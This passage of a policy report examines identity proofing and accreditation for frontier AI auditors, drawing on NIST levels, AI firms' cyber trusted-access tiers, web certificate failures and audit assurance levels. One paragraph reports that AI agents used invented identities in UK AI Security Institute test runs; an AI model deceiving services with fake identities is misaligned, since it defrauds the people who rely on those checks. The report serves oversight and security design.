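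The European "high" grade corresponds roughly to level 3 on both American scales. The European rules give member states more freedom over method, so a high grade does not always mean that an official met the applicant in person. A developer that accepts both European and American grades should read the requirements before treating them as equal.

### Identifying a company

The NIST levels cover only people, so Osier must separately establish that Marlpit exists, who controls it, and whether Amory may act for it.

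Legal existence is the easiest of these to establish. Osier can look Marlpit up in the official company register and confirm that it is active. It should record the registration number and jurisdiction as well as the name, because companies in different places can share a name. Many firms also have a legal entity identifier, a unique 20-character code from a global system set up for financial markets. The reliability of these records depends on the registers they come from. For many years the British register largely accepted directors' details without checking them, and compulsory identity checks for new directors began only in November 2025.

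Control means who owns Marlpit or can direct its decisions. Ownership registers often list only holders above a threshold, commonly 25 per cent. A rival developer with a fifth of Marlpit's shares might not appear, so Osier would have to ask for the full list of shareholders and make Marlpit liable for a false answer.

Impostors have the best chance of succeeding when they falsely claim authority to act for a company. Someone can send a genuine register extract for a company she has never worked for. Osier therefore needs a director named in the register to confirm in writing which employees may act for Marlpit. It should reach that director through contact details it found independently, not those in the application. The EU's 2015 rules grade this link between a person and a company separately. For a high grade, the representative must have passed identity proofing at the high level, and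 an authoritative source must support the link.

### An invented policy with three tiers

The table applies NIST's method to three kinds of access. The first row belongs to a public registry of auditors and the other two to Osier.

**Illustration only: an invented policy, not one that any authority or company has adopted**

| What the auditor gets | Harm if an impostor gets it | Proofing | Authentication | Re-check |
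|---|---|---|---|---|
| An entry in a public registry | Low: developers trust a false listing, and the real firm loses business until someone corrects it | Identity assurance level 1 for the person who applies; register look-up; code posted to the company's registered office | Authenticator assurance level 2 | Every year, and before any change of contact details |
| Selected confidential documents | Moderate: trade secrets reach a rival and cannot be recalled | Identity assurance level 2 for each reader; ownership and authority of the firm | Authenticator assurance level 2, with phishing resistance compulsory | Staff list every month; ownership at the start of each audit |
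| Systems that hold the model weights | High: a stolen model can harm people anywhere, permanently | Identity assurance level 3 for each person; full ownership review | Authenticator assurance level 3, on Osier's premises | Employment every working day; account lapses after a week unless renewed |

A false registry entry gives no access to anything, and the registry can delete it, so the harm is low. The posted code guards against the fraud described earlier, in which an impostor registered as Marlpit with her own telephone number, because she would also have had to intercept a letter to Marlpit's office. Low harm would normally put the login at level 1 too. But anyone who took over Marlpit's account could replace its telephone number with their own and repeat the fraud, so the policy sets the login above level 1.

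A leak of the documents in the second row could erase Osier's lead over a competitor, which is serious but would mainly harm Osier. Level 2 suits this row only if readers see "selected" documents, because NIST's typical user at authenticator assurance level 2 sees limited proprietary information, while someone who can open many proprietary records belongs at level 3. Osier can therefore either give each reader only the folders they need or require the stricter login for everyone. A list of unfixed security weaknesses should move to the third row, since it could help a thief reach the weights.

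For the weights, an in-person check is worth the cost because the harm falls on strangers and nobody can undo it. But a strict identity check would not stop a genuine Marlpit employee who had taken a bribe, so Osier would also want two people present whenever anyone accesses the weights, and equipment that prevents copying.

The re-check intervals are the least certain part. NIST limits how long a login lasts but sets no schedule for repeating identity proofing. Instead, its *Identity Proofing Requirements* make each proofing service write down the conditions that would trigger a new check. The intervals in the table are based on how quickly an outdated fact could do damage. If Amory resigns but keeps her access to the document room until the end of the month, she can read a few folders. If she had access to the weights, she might do serious damage in one afternoon.

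### Identity checks for hacking tools

AI companies already run schemes of this kind for customers who want help with computer security. People use the same skills to find a flaw whether they want to repair it or break in, so OpenAI and Anthropic relax their models' refusals for users who have passed additional checks.

OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, individuals verify their identity on a web page, while companies request access for a team. OpenAI added further tiers in April, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that objective criteria, such as identity verification, were better than having the company choose who gets to defend themselves. Anthropic was more restrictive at the time, giving its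 Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how the models' responses differ by tier. The ordinary model refused to write a working attack on a published software flaw, while the model with trusted access wrote one, along with a vulnerable server to test it on. The trusted-access model, too, declined when asked to run the attack against a live address, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, built the tool to do it. Since 1 June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on phishing-resistant account security. Organisations can instead declare that their own login system is phishing-resistant.

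Anthropic has since moved to tiers as well. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as updated on 6 October, has three:

| Anthropic tier | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to incidents | Authorised attacks on a company's own systems | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and the like |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
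| Account security | Two-factor login; software access keys replaced weekly | Also phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, background checks | Also single sign-on, malware protection |
| Evidence of fitness | Description of the security work | Testing accreditation, professional certificates or similar | Authority to test such systems; review with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
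| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

The basic identity evidence is nearly the same in every tier. The person applying may need a government photo ID and a live selfie, and an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Higher tiers require more secure accounts and stronger evidence that the applicant does this work for a living. Anthropic lists no in-person check, even for the top tier.

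That is weaker proofing than the illustrative policy requires for model weights, but customers in these programmes send requests to a model that stays on the company's computers. Anthropic requires them to let it retain data, with some exceptions, so that it can monitor for misuse, and it can withdraw access at any time. OpenAI also warns that it may limit uses it cannot see. A company that can monitor impostors and cut them off can accept a somewhat greater risk of admitting one than a developer that hands over its weights and loses both abilities.

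Anthropic's check is weaker on security, because organisations attest to their own controls and a careless firm can claim controls it doesn't have. Anthropic is stricter about evidence of skill. It asks for links to public registries or certification directories that it can verify itself, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

NIST recommends that services track how many applicants pass each type of identity proofing and how much confirmed fraud follows. Such figures from OpenAI and Anthropic would be the best available evidence on whether remote checks are good enough for AI auditors. The companies' published conditions list only what they ask of applicants.

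Both companies must also handle software that logs in for its user, a case NIST says its guidelines do not explicitly address. Marlpit would probably run thousands of automated tests on Osier's model, using an access key instead of Amory's fingerprint. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 45.6 per cent of organisations run AI agents on shared keys. With a shared key, Osier could not tell which person or program had made a request. Anthropic's weekly replacement rule limits how long a stolen key works, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys even in the lowest tier.

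### Forged faces and forged documents

Remote proofing depends on pictures, which generative AI has made easy to forge. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of an attacker who has a stolen driving licence and uses a deepfake video to impersonate the person on it. The attacker may also be able to bypass the camera with an injection attack, in which software feeds the forged video directly into the connection and the proofing service receives it as though a camera had recorded it.

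NIST says all types of remote proofing are vulnerable in some way, including live video calls with a trained agent. It requires services to:

- look for signs that the video does not come from a real camera, such as a virtual camera or a device emulator
- analyse submitted images and video for traces of manipulation
- exchange data only over authenticated, protected channels
- on live calls, train agents to notice delays or inconsistent skin tone, and make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between her face and the camera.

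It also recommends that services authenticate the camera or device. None of these measures fully solves the problem, and NIST admits that even live capture combined with tests for a real human face does not cover every case.

Checks that meet the numerical limits can still make errors. Software that compares a face with a photograph is allowed to wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons. Tests for masks, replayed videos and similar tricks must keep the success rate of impostors below 7 per cent. Software that inspects documents is allowed to accept up to 10 per cent of forgeries. An impostor who puts her own photograph on a forged licence doesn't need to fake a face, because hers will match. If each forgery had an independent 10 per cent chance of being accepted, her chance of at least one success in seven attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent.

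Real attempts are not independent, and the service would also check the licence details against official records and watch for repeated attempts from one device. The calculation still shows why a photograph of a document is a poor basis for the second tier of the illustrative policy. Osier could require a passport chip instead, because generative AI can draw a convincing passport but cannot produce a government's digital signature. The chip would not stop an applicant from faking their face, which is best prevented by having them appear in person, as level 3 requires.

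AI agents can also use fake identities, as they did in runs at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026. An invented name is enough wherever a service accepts people's details without checking them. Level 1 proofing would at least force an agent to obtain a forged or stolen document that matched official records. NIST sets countermeasures against forgery, impersonation and automated enrolment without treating AI as a separate type of threat. That seems right for proofing, because the service needs to find out whether the claimed applicant is really there, and a human forger should fail the same test as an AI agent.

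### Did stricter web certificates help anyone?

Stronger identity tiers are only useful if relying parties act on them. Website certificates were a long test of this. An ordinary certificate shows that its holder controls a web address. From 2007, certificate authorities also sold "extended validation" certificates, which they issued after checking that a company legally existed and that the applicant had authority to act for it. Browsers displayed the company's name beside the address, often in green, so that customers could tell a bank's site from a criminal's copy.

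In December 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll showed how to defeat this without forging anything. He registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and obtained an extended-validation certificate for it. The well-known payments company Stripe is registered in Delaware. Browsers displayed both companies' names the same way, and Apple's Safari hid the web address, the only thing that would have exposed him. He reported that this cost about $177 and took less than an hour of his time.

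The certificate authority had correctly verified that Carroll's company existed, that he controlled it, and that its name was "Stripe, Inc". But the name was unique only within one American state, so visitors could not tell from it whether this was the Stripe they had in mind.

Christopher Thompson and colleagues, mostly at Google, then tested whether people noticed the indicator. In *The Web's Identity Crisis* (2019), they hid it from some Chrome users and compared their behaviour with that of users who could still see it. Most measures did not change. In accompanying surveys, changing or removing the company name made little difference to how people judged a login page. Chrome and Firefox removed the name from the address bar that autumn.

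Proofing companies still has some use. The study concerned people glancing at a browser while doing something else, whereas Osier's security staff would examine one auditor over days, with a strong reason to get it right. The hospital group that buys Osier's model is more like the people in the study. If a certificate carried a gold badge for strict identity checks, a busy purchasing manager would probably not notice when a supplier's badge was silver or missing.

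Both results are reasons to have software make the comparison. Osier could record Marlpit's registration number and jurisdiction when the contract is signed, and configure its systems to refuse any credential that lacks them or falls below the required level. Nobody would need to recognise a name or remember what a colour means, and Carroll's trick would fail because his company had a different number.

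### What strict checks cost small and foreign auditors

A service that does level 3 proofing keeps biometric samples of the people who audit AI companies. Foreign intelligence services would find these samples useful, and nobody can change a fingerprint after a leak. NIST requires proofing services to process only the personal information the check needs and to publish how long they keep biometrics. It also lets an outside service do the proofing and tell the developer only the result, so Osier would learn that Amory had passed at level 3 without holding her passport. Having one service check every auditor would mean fewer copies of these records but would make that service a very attractive target, so several competing services might be safer.

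Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that identity checks on Claude users will bring frustration, lost customers and disputes over whether appeals are fair. Professional auditors will tolerate more than ordinary users because the check comes with paid work. The greater danger for them is exclusion. An auditor in Nairobi may have documents that an American service cannot validate, and an in-person session could mean an international flight for each member of the team. The burden also falls on young firms. Under Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and recent evidence of client work, so a new one can qualify only for the lower tier, however good its staff are.

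Some of this exclusion is intended, because an impostor would use a newly registered company. But if only large firms in rich countries can pass, developers will choose from a short list of auditors who depend heavily on them for business, and the loss of independence may outweigh the gain in security.

Osier can reduce the cost by keeping the strictest tier small. Perhaps three of Marlpit's thirty employees need access to systems that hold the weights. The others can work from documents or have no access at all. A kiosk controlled by the proofing service satisfies NIST's level 3 even if it is in another country, so the Nairobi team might not have to fly. At levels 1 and 2, NIST recommends trusted referees, who are staff trained to help applicants without standard documents.

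Automated checks also reject genuine people. NIST allows face comparison software to wrongly reject one in every hundred genuine attempts, and allows the error rate for any demographic group to be up to 25 per cent higher than the overall rate. Software that just met both limits could turn away one in eighty genuine applicants from one group. NIST therefore requires proofing services to provide an easy-to-find way to complain and to assess whether it resolves people's problems.

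## Why separate the identity check from the decision to certify?

Suppose a single official at an accreditation body examines Marlpit's company documents, judges whether its staff can test an AI model, and signs the accreditation. Anyone who wants a false accreditation then has to deceive or bribe only her. If the body gives these jobs to different people, her colleagues may notice her mistakes, and she can't accredit a friend's firm by herself.

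Web certificate authorities and management-system certifiers both split the work of certification, but at different points. The best-documented failure occurred on the web, where one of the largest certificate authorities let outside partners do the checking and hardly supervised them.

### Identity in one chapter, issuance in another

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Policy and Certification Practices Framework* (Chokhani, Ford and colleagues, 2003), known to engineers as RFC 3647, sets out a template for the rules of a certificate system. The rules for public web certificates still follow its outline.

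The third of the template's nine chapters, "identification and authentication", covers which documents an applicant must show, whether she must appear in person, and how the issuer confirms that she may act for a company. NIST calls most of this identity proofing. The fourth chapter covers the life of the certificate, including who may apply for it, who approves or rejects the application, and how the issuer signs, renews and revokes it.

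The issuer of a certificate checks the applicant's identity and then approves or rejects her, "perhaps upon the application of certain criteria". These criteria, called issuance rules, are the conditions she must meet beyond proving her identity. An ordinary web certificate has hardly any, since an applicant can get one by proving that she controls the web address. An AI auditor's accreditation would depend mostly on these rules.

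The template also divides work between organisations. A registration authority checks applicants and may approve or reject them, but only the certificate authority signs certificates, after confirming that the approval came from a registration authority entitled to give it. One clerk at the registration authority can still both examine an applicant's passport and approve the application. To prevent that, the system's designers have to use the template's fifth chapter to specify which roles one person may not combine and how many people each task needs. An AI regime that copied only the split between the two authorities could leave the same clerk to check identity and judge competence.

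### What the policy requires and how an issuer does it

Chokhani and colleagues distinguish a certificate policy, which states what participants must do and can bind many issuers, from a certification practice statement, which describes how one issuer meets those requirements. In their example, the US government writes one policy for confidential personnel records, and each department that issues certificates explains in its own statement how it complies. An issuer may publish only a summary of its statement, because the full version could help an attacker.

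For AI auditors, the two documents might look like this.

**Illustration only: invented rules**

| Subject | Policy, for every accreditor | Practice statement of one accreditor |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity assurance level 2 for the person who applies | Applicants scan a passport chip with a phone; trained staff handle the failures |
| Competence | A practical test for each kind of audit in the scope | Applicants examine a practice model in which the accreditor has hidden faults |
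| Decision | Nobody who examined the applicant may vote | Three panel members, one from outside, vote every month |
| Publication | A public log entry before the accreditation takes effect | Software sends the entry to two logs and writes to the firm's registered office |

Whoever supervises the accreditor can then check whether its methods would satisfy the policy if followed, and whether staff follow them. The accreditor can also change its methods without changing the policy. If forgers learn to defeat the phone scan, the accreditor only has to rewrite its own statement.

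### How a certificate shows its tier

Each policy has a unique number, and the issuer puts that number in the certificate. A relying party can then set its software to accept only certificates issued under policies it considers strict enough. Chokhani and colleagues report that the Canadian government had eight such policies, four for digital signatures and four for encryption. Each set had one policy each for rudimentary, basic, medium and high assurance.

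In another hypothetical example, an airline system has two certificate policies. Any employee in the company directory automatically gets a general-purpose certificate. An employee who may spend the airline's money has to visit the security office, show a badge, sign an agreement and collect a hardware token. Her certificate carries the numbers of both policies, so a payment system can accept it and refuse a colleague's certificate that carries only the general-purpose number.

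Public web certificates work similarly. CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that certificate authorities and browser makers agree on, reserve separate numbers for certificates whose issuer checked control of a web address, an organisation's identity or an individual's identity. Marlpit's accreditation could carry one number for the strength of the identity check and another for the competence test Marlpit passed. Osier could then require different tiers for its document room and for the systems that hold its model weights, as in the three-tier example policy, without having anyone reread Marlpit's file.

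However, the number is only the issuer's claim. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, investigated the certificate authority Symantec and recorded its inquiry in *CA/Symantec Issues*. According to that record, Symantec once issued a certificate containing a number that signified compliance with the industry's rules, even though the certificate's key was too short to comply. Mozilla accepted that this was an oversight.

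Relying parties' software also has to read the policy number. From 2009, Symantec signed certificates for a US government hub that connects many agencies' systems. As a result, as far as Mozilla could tell, browsers trusted every certificate in the federal system, including some from issuers that nobody had audited. Symantec blamed the browsers for ignoring the policy numbers that the government used to limit trust. Osier would be wise to test that its login system refuses a credential from the wrong tier.

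If a Californian accreditor accepts a French one as its equal, it could also end up trusting a third accreditor that the French one accepts but the Californians have never examined. The template lets an issuer block such chains, so it can trust one partner without having to trust all of that partner's partners.

### Auditors who may not decide

ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015), the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, separates the decision from the audit rather than from the identity check. The people who grant, refuse or withdraw a certificate must be different from those who carried out the audit. Two auditors who spend a week at Osier will get to know its staff and may want to spare them bad news. A colleague who never went there reads their report and makes the decision, and can question a recommendation to certify if the report also describes a serious fault.

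The same rule applies one level up, to national accreditors. European cooperation for Accreditation says that the people who assess an applicant must be different from those who decide whether to accredit it.

The separate decision is only useful if the person making it understands the evidence, so the standard requires that person to be competent too. European cooperation for Accreditation considered a question about an Italian certifier that would make all its decisions worldwide at a hub in a country such as India, with staff who had not shown the relevant knowledge. Such staff could confirm that the auditors had completed every part of the form, but not that the findings made sense. AI accreditors would face a similar problem even without a remote hub, because few people can judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and many of them probably know one another. Bringing in outsiders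 to make the decision would help, and European cooperation for Accreditation allows this if they are competent and the certifier keeps control of the process.

The rule does not remove the financial conflict of interest, because the auditor and the decision-maker both work for a firm that loses revenue if the client leaves. Accredia (2016), Italy's accreditation body, quotes the standard's acknowledgement that payment by the client is a potential threat to a certifier's impartiality. When a certifier depends on very few clients, Accredia inspects more of its files and examines its balance sheet, but tolerates the dependence if the certifier manages the risk. Most specialist AI auditors would start out dependent on very few clients, because there are only a handful of frontier developers to serve.

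### Marlpit's application

Suppose Marlpit applies to an accreditor that combines both approaches and has five sets of hands.

An identity officer first confirms that Marlpit exists, that Ruth Amory is who she claims to be, and that a director has authorised her to apply. He sends his colleagues a result and a case number, and has no say in whether Marlpit is competent. If he carelessly passes an impostor, or takes a bribe from her, she still has to pass a test that he does not mark before she is accredited. That would stop an ordinary fraudster, but not a skilled team from a foreign intelligence service, which could bribe him and then pass the test honestly, since nobody later in the process checks the passports again.

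Two assessors then give Marlpit's team the practice model and count how many of the hidden faults the team finds. If one assessor has taken a bribe and praises a poor performance, the panel that decides on certification can compare his report with the test records. If he has also falsified the records, the panel will probably miss the deception. The accreditor can make the records harder to falsify by having the test software send its results straight to the panel.

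Dividing the work also creates a weakness that a single official would not have. The identity officer checked Amory, and the assessors tested whoever turned up. Marlpit could hire five skilled freelancers for the day, and neither file would show a problem. Somebody has to authenticate the people who sit the test, and the accreditation should lapse or be narrowed if they leave.

The panel reads both files and votes. Suppose Marlpit asked for accreditation in computer security and biological risk, but the assessors tested only its computer security. An assessor who likes the firm might overlook the gap, but a panel member who has never met anyone from Marlpit has no reason to. The panel cannot correct an error that appears in neither file. Its independence also offers little protection if the accreditor's director appoints all three members and wants Marlpit's fee.

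Issuance can be almost automatic. Software signs the accreditation only if the identity officer and the panel have each signed an approval with their own key. A technician who wants to accredit her cousin's firm has neither approval, and a panel member who has both still can't operate the signing key. But the software doesn't check whether a decision is sound, and an administrator who can rewrite the software can remove the approval requirement. Requiring two people to approve any change to the software would at least prevent an administrator from doing this alone.

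Finally, the software publishes an entry in a public log and writes to Marlpit's registered office, which gives the real Marlpit a chance to find out if the applicant was an impostor.

### Changing one part at a time

When one officer checks identity and another decides whether to certify, neither can accredit an auditor alone. A fraudster would have to bribe both, and an officer who refuses may report the attempt. If one officer in fifty would take a bribe, the chance that two officers chosen independently both would is 1 in 2,500. Colleagues share a manager, a workplace and habits, so the actual chance would be higher.

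Separate records are also easier to update. If the policy changes next year and auditors of biological risk must pass a harder test, Marlpit's staff can retake the test without having their passports photographed again. If the accreditor discovers that its face-matching software was faulty, it can repeat the identity checks and keep the test results.

Web certificate rules already set separate time limits for reusing checks of an organisation's identity and of its control of a web address. Control of an address can change overnight, though a company's legal identity seldom does. Under the CA/Browser Forum rules in force since March 2026, an issuer may reuse an identity check for 398 days but a check of address control for only 200. The 200-day limit falls to 10 days in March 2029, when certificates will last at most 47 days. An issuer could then base eight or nine successive certificates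 on one identity check, while confirming control of the address again for each.

One identity check could also serve several schemes. Marlpit might want to register under AB 1405, seek designation under SB 813 and test models for developers that have signed the European code. Each scheme could accept the same proof of Marlpit's identity and apply its own standard of competence. But a single bad identity check would then admit an impostor to all of them.

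### Symantec's two scandals

A certificate authority can issue a certificate for a web address whose owner never asked for one. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that several organisations run, makes this hard to hide. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends the certificate's contents to a log, which returns a signed receipt. Chrome warns users away from sites whose certificates lack receipts. Each log combines all its entries into one short code and signs it. If the operator later altered or deleted an entry, the code would no longer match, and anyone who had kept the earlier code could prove the change. The logs accept wrongful certificates along with proper ones, so they are useful only if somebody checks them. Google, for example, can use software to find every certificate that names google.com and check that it asked for each one.

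In September 2015, Google found a certificate that it had not asked for. Symantec investigated and admitted that its staff had issued 23 test certificates without the permission of the five organisations that owned the addresses. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Sleevi and his colleagues at Google then found several more questionable certificates in a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates, covering 76 addresses, and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had ever registered.

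According to Symantec's own report, which Mozilla quotes, the great majority of these certificates arose because the company kept issuing test certificates for unregistered addresses after industry rules stopped allowing it in April 2014. The report also described failures to keep formally separate roles apart in practice. Some quality-assurance staff could use old software tools to obtain certificates that no identity checker reviewed. Identity checkers sometimes skipped steps when a colleague made the request, or requested test certificates themselves. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

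That requirement soon exposed a larger problem. According to Symantec's *Issue T*, an independent researcher named Andrew Ayer posted on 19 January 2017 about certificates he had found, which led to CrossCert, a South Korean company that Symantec used as a registration authority. An inquiry then confirmed 127 wrongly issued certificates. Symantec said that 93 of them gave the organisation's name as "test", and that CrossCert had issued the latest of those the day before Ayer's post. Symantec explained that its own staff had taken no part in the checks because CrossCert was an audited registration authority.

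CrossCert and three other partners were called registration authorities, but they could both check applicants and issue certificates, two powers that RFC 3647 separates. Mozilla found that they had independent authority to issue certificates under Symantec's name, and that nothing in a certificate showed which company had done the work. CrossCert's employees could also override some of the warnings from Symantec's system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides.

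Symantec relied on annual audits to check whether its partners did their job. One partner, CrossCert, had narrowed its audit to save money, so the audit no longer covered all the certificates CrossCert could issue. Symantec didn't notice until 2017. A second partner used an unlicensed auditor until 2016, and a later audit found untrained staff issuing certificates over an insecure network. A third had never been audited against the industry's basic rules. Symantec argued that CrossCert's auditor had failed it. Mozilla thought this was hardly an excuse, because Symantec had not read the audits closely enough to see what they left out.

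The number of bad certificates is uncertain. Google Chrome's engineers said in March 2017 that the 127 had grown to at least 30,000. Redmondmag (2017) reported that Symantec disputed the charge of improper validation. Symantec's list of the four partners' active certificates adds up to 31,489, so Google was probably counting every certificate that relied on the partners' checks, whether or not anyone had shown it to be wrong. Most may well have been accurate, but Symantec could no longer prove it because much of the evidence consisted of the partners' own records. Some bad checks could also have affected certificates issued after the partnerships ended, because the rules then let an issuer reuse identity data for up to 39 months.

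Browser makers could not stop trusting Symantec's certificates all at once, because they accounted for 42 per cent of the certificate checks that Firefox recorded and the websites using them had done nothing wrong. Google (2017) announced a staged withdrawal of trust that September, after Symantec had agreed to sell its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Chrome's first step against existing certificates was to reject those issued before June 2016, when Symantec had to start logging every certificate it issued. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* calls these older certificates the most at-risk.

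An AI accreditor could become just as hard to remove. If it had accredited most of the world's AI auditors and then lost everyone's trust, honest auditors would lose their standing along with the rest, and developers that need yearly audits would have few auditors to hire. Having several accreditors from the start would be safer.

### What issuers may still delegate

In July 2017, the CA/Browser Forum voted to forbid certificate authorities from letting outside parties check who controls a web address. Mozilla's *Delegation of Domain / Email Validation to Third Parties* applies the same ban to the corresponding check for e-mail certificates. An authority may still delegate checks of an organisation's or a person's identity, but it must bind the outside party by contract to follow the rules and keep records. An authority may also let a large company approve certificates for its own staff and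 machines, but it must first confirm that the addresses belong to the company and must monitor how the company uses this power.

These limits complicate the case for separation because they moved the most important check back to the issuer. An outside checker adds protection if the issuer reviews its work, but if the issuer signs whatever arrives, the checker in effect does both jobs and the issuer's name hides this. An AI accreditor should therefore care more about having different people do each job, with records that a colleague reads, than about using different companies. It could reasonably buy identity checks from a specialist service, provided that it rechecks a random sample and names the service on each accreditation, neither of which Symantec did with its partners.

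Even on the web, the rules for supervising delegated work are incomplete. In the edition that took effect in June 2026, the Forum still says it expects a future version to contain more comprehensive audit requirements.

Separating the two steps is also expensive. The accreditor in Marlpit's case needs at least seven people to handle one application, for a profession that may have only a few dozen firms. A small accreditor can manage by borrowing panel members and automating the signature, but applicants will wait longer and pay more than if one competent official did everything.

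### What a log of AI accreditations would show

A public log of accreditations could list each auditor's name and company registration number, the accreditor, the kinds of audit covered, the policy numbers and the date. Osier's software would have to refuse any accreditation without a log receipt, because otherwise a corrupt accreditor would leave its false accreditations out of the log.

The real Marlpit could then discover an accreditation it never requested. The accreditor could not backdate an entry after a scandal, or quietly add biological risk to the scope of a firm it had tested only on computer security. Logs of web certificates hold billions of entries, so only software can search them, but a journalist could read every entry for a few dozen AI auditors in an afternoon. If the accreditor also had to log refusals, the journalist could see whether it ever turned anyone down.

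The log would be much worse at exposing bad judgement. Outsiders could spot CrossCert's errors because some certificates named a company called "test", which doesn't exist. Mozilla's file on the case also lists certificates for example.com, an address reserved for use in manuals. But in the log, an accreditation Marlpit had bought from a crooked assessor would look the same as one it had earned. The accreditor could log a short code computed from each assessment report. This would keep the report secret and let investigators confirm later that nobody had rewritten it, but they would still need a reason to investigate.

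No one would be likely to complain about an invented auditor, such as a new company with a plausible name and false directors, because it would not be impersonating a real firm. Similarly, the owner of google.com could object to a certificate in its name, but nobody owned the unregistered addresses on 2,458 of the certificates. The accreditor's own identity check would therefore be the main defence against an invented auditor.

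Nobody can delete entries from such a log, so it should list firms but not their staff. An intelligence service could use a permanent public list of the people with access to frontier model weights to decide whom to approach.

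## What must an auditor prove beyond its identity, and to whom?

Once an identity officer has confirmed that Marlpit Assurance is a real firm, an accreditor still has to decide what work the firm is fit to do. That depends on how much an audit should establish. An auditor who spends three weeks questioning a finished model needs less skill, and much less independence, than one who has to rule out that the developer is hiding a second model. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed accrediting frontier auditors, along with a scale for how much an audit should establish.

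### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a developer. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| | Level 1 (limited) | Level 2 (moderate) | Level 3 (high) | Level 4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Samples of training logs, records of computing power, safety documents, staff interviews | The inside of every model, training data, any process or decision | Tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself, short-notice inspections |
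| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; practice that departs from policy | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; any intentional concealment | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised chips | Entirely new ways of cheating; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
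| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Achievable at once | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027, with large investment | Possibly late 2027, with large investment |
| Who audits | One organisation or a small team | Accredited organisations, with specialist subcontractors | Several accredited auditors, whose work an oversight body can inspect | Accredited lead auditors, probably with government involvement |

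Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates highly uncertain. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

Suppose Marlpit examines Osier's new model at level 1. Marlpit's staff send the model requests for three weeks and find that it can write a working attack on a bank's software. They would not find out that Osier also runs a more capable model internally, because at this level they mostly take Osier's word for what exists. At level 2 they would rerun a sample of Osier's own tests, and might discover that it had published only the flattering results. They would need level 3 to notice a secret training run, because at that level they can compare Osier's use of computing power with the runs it has declared. At level 4 they would assume that Osier is actively trying to fool them, and would take apart a sample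 of chips to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think governments may one day need level 4 audits to verify an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

The scale grades the whole audit, not just the auditor's skill. If Osier allows only three weeks of queries, even the best auditor can offer no more than level 1. A hospital group that reads "audited by an accredited firm" would therefore still need to know the audit's level.

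The auditor's obligations become stricter with each level. At level 1, it must disclose conflicts of interest. At level 2, it also needs accreditation, a waiting period for staff who move between auditor and developer, and income from a range of clients. At level 3, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit.

An auditor will find it hard to get a range of clients. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees. If all its clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. Marlpit, which earns a third of its income from Osier, would be far above either limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, and point out that auditors could also take on other work.

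### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers promised access to evaluators before there was an accreditation programme. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring independent evaluators into his company with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies then signed the White House accord. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that this left open who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and who they would report to.

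Anthropic gave its first detailed answer to this question on 15 October. Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now have desks and company computers at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can see about as much as the company's own risk-assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that the company fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. For the same reason, METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

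Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks and incidents. It can require METR to redact narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest, where evaluators examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Both can truthfully call themselves Anthropic's outside evaluators, so that description doesn't show whether an evaluator is free to publish unfavourable findings.

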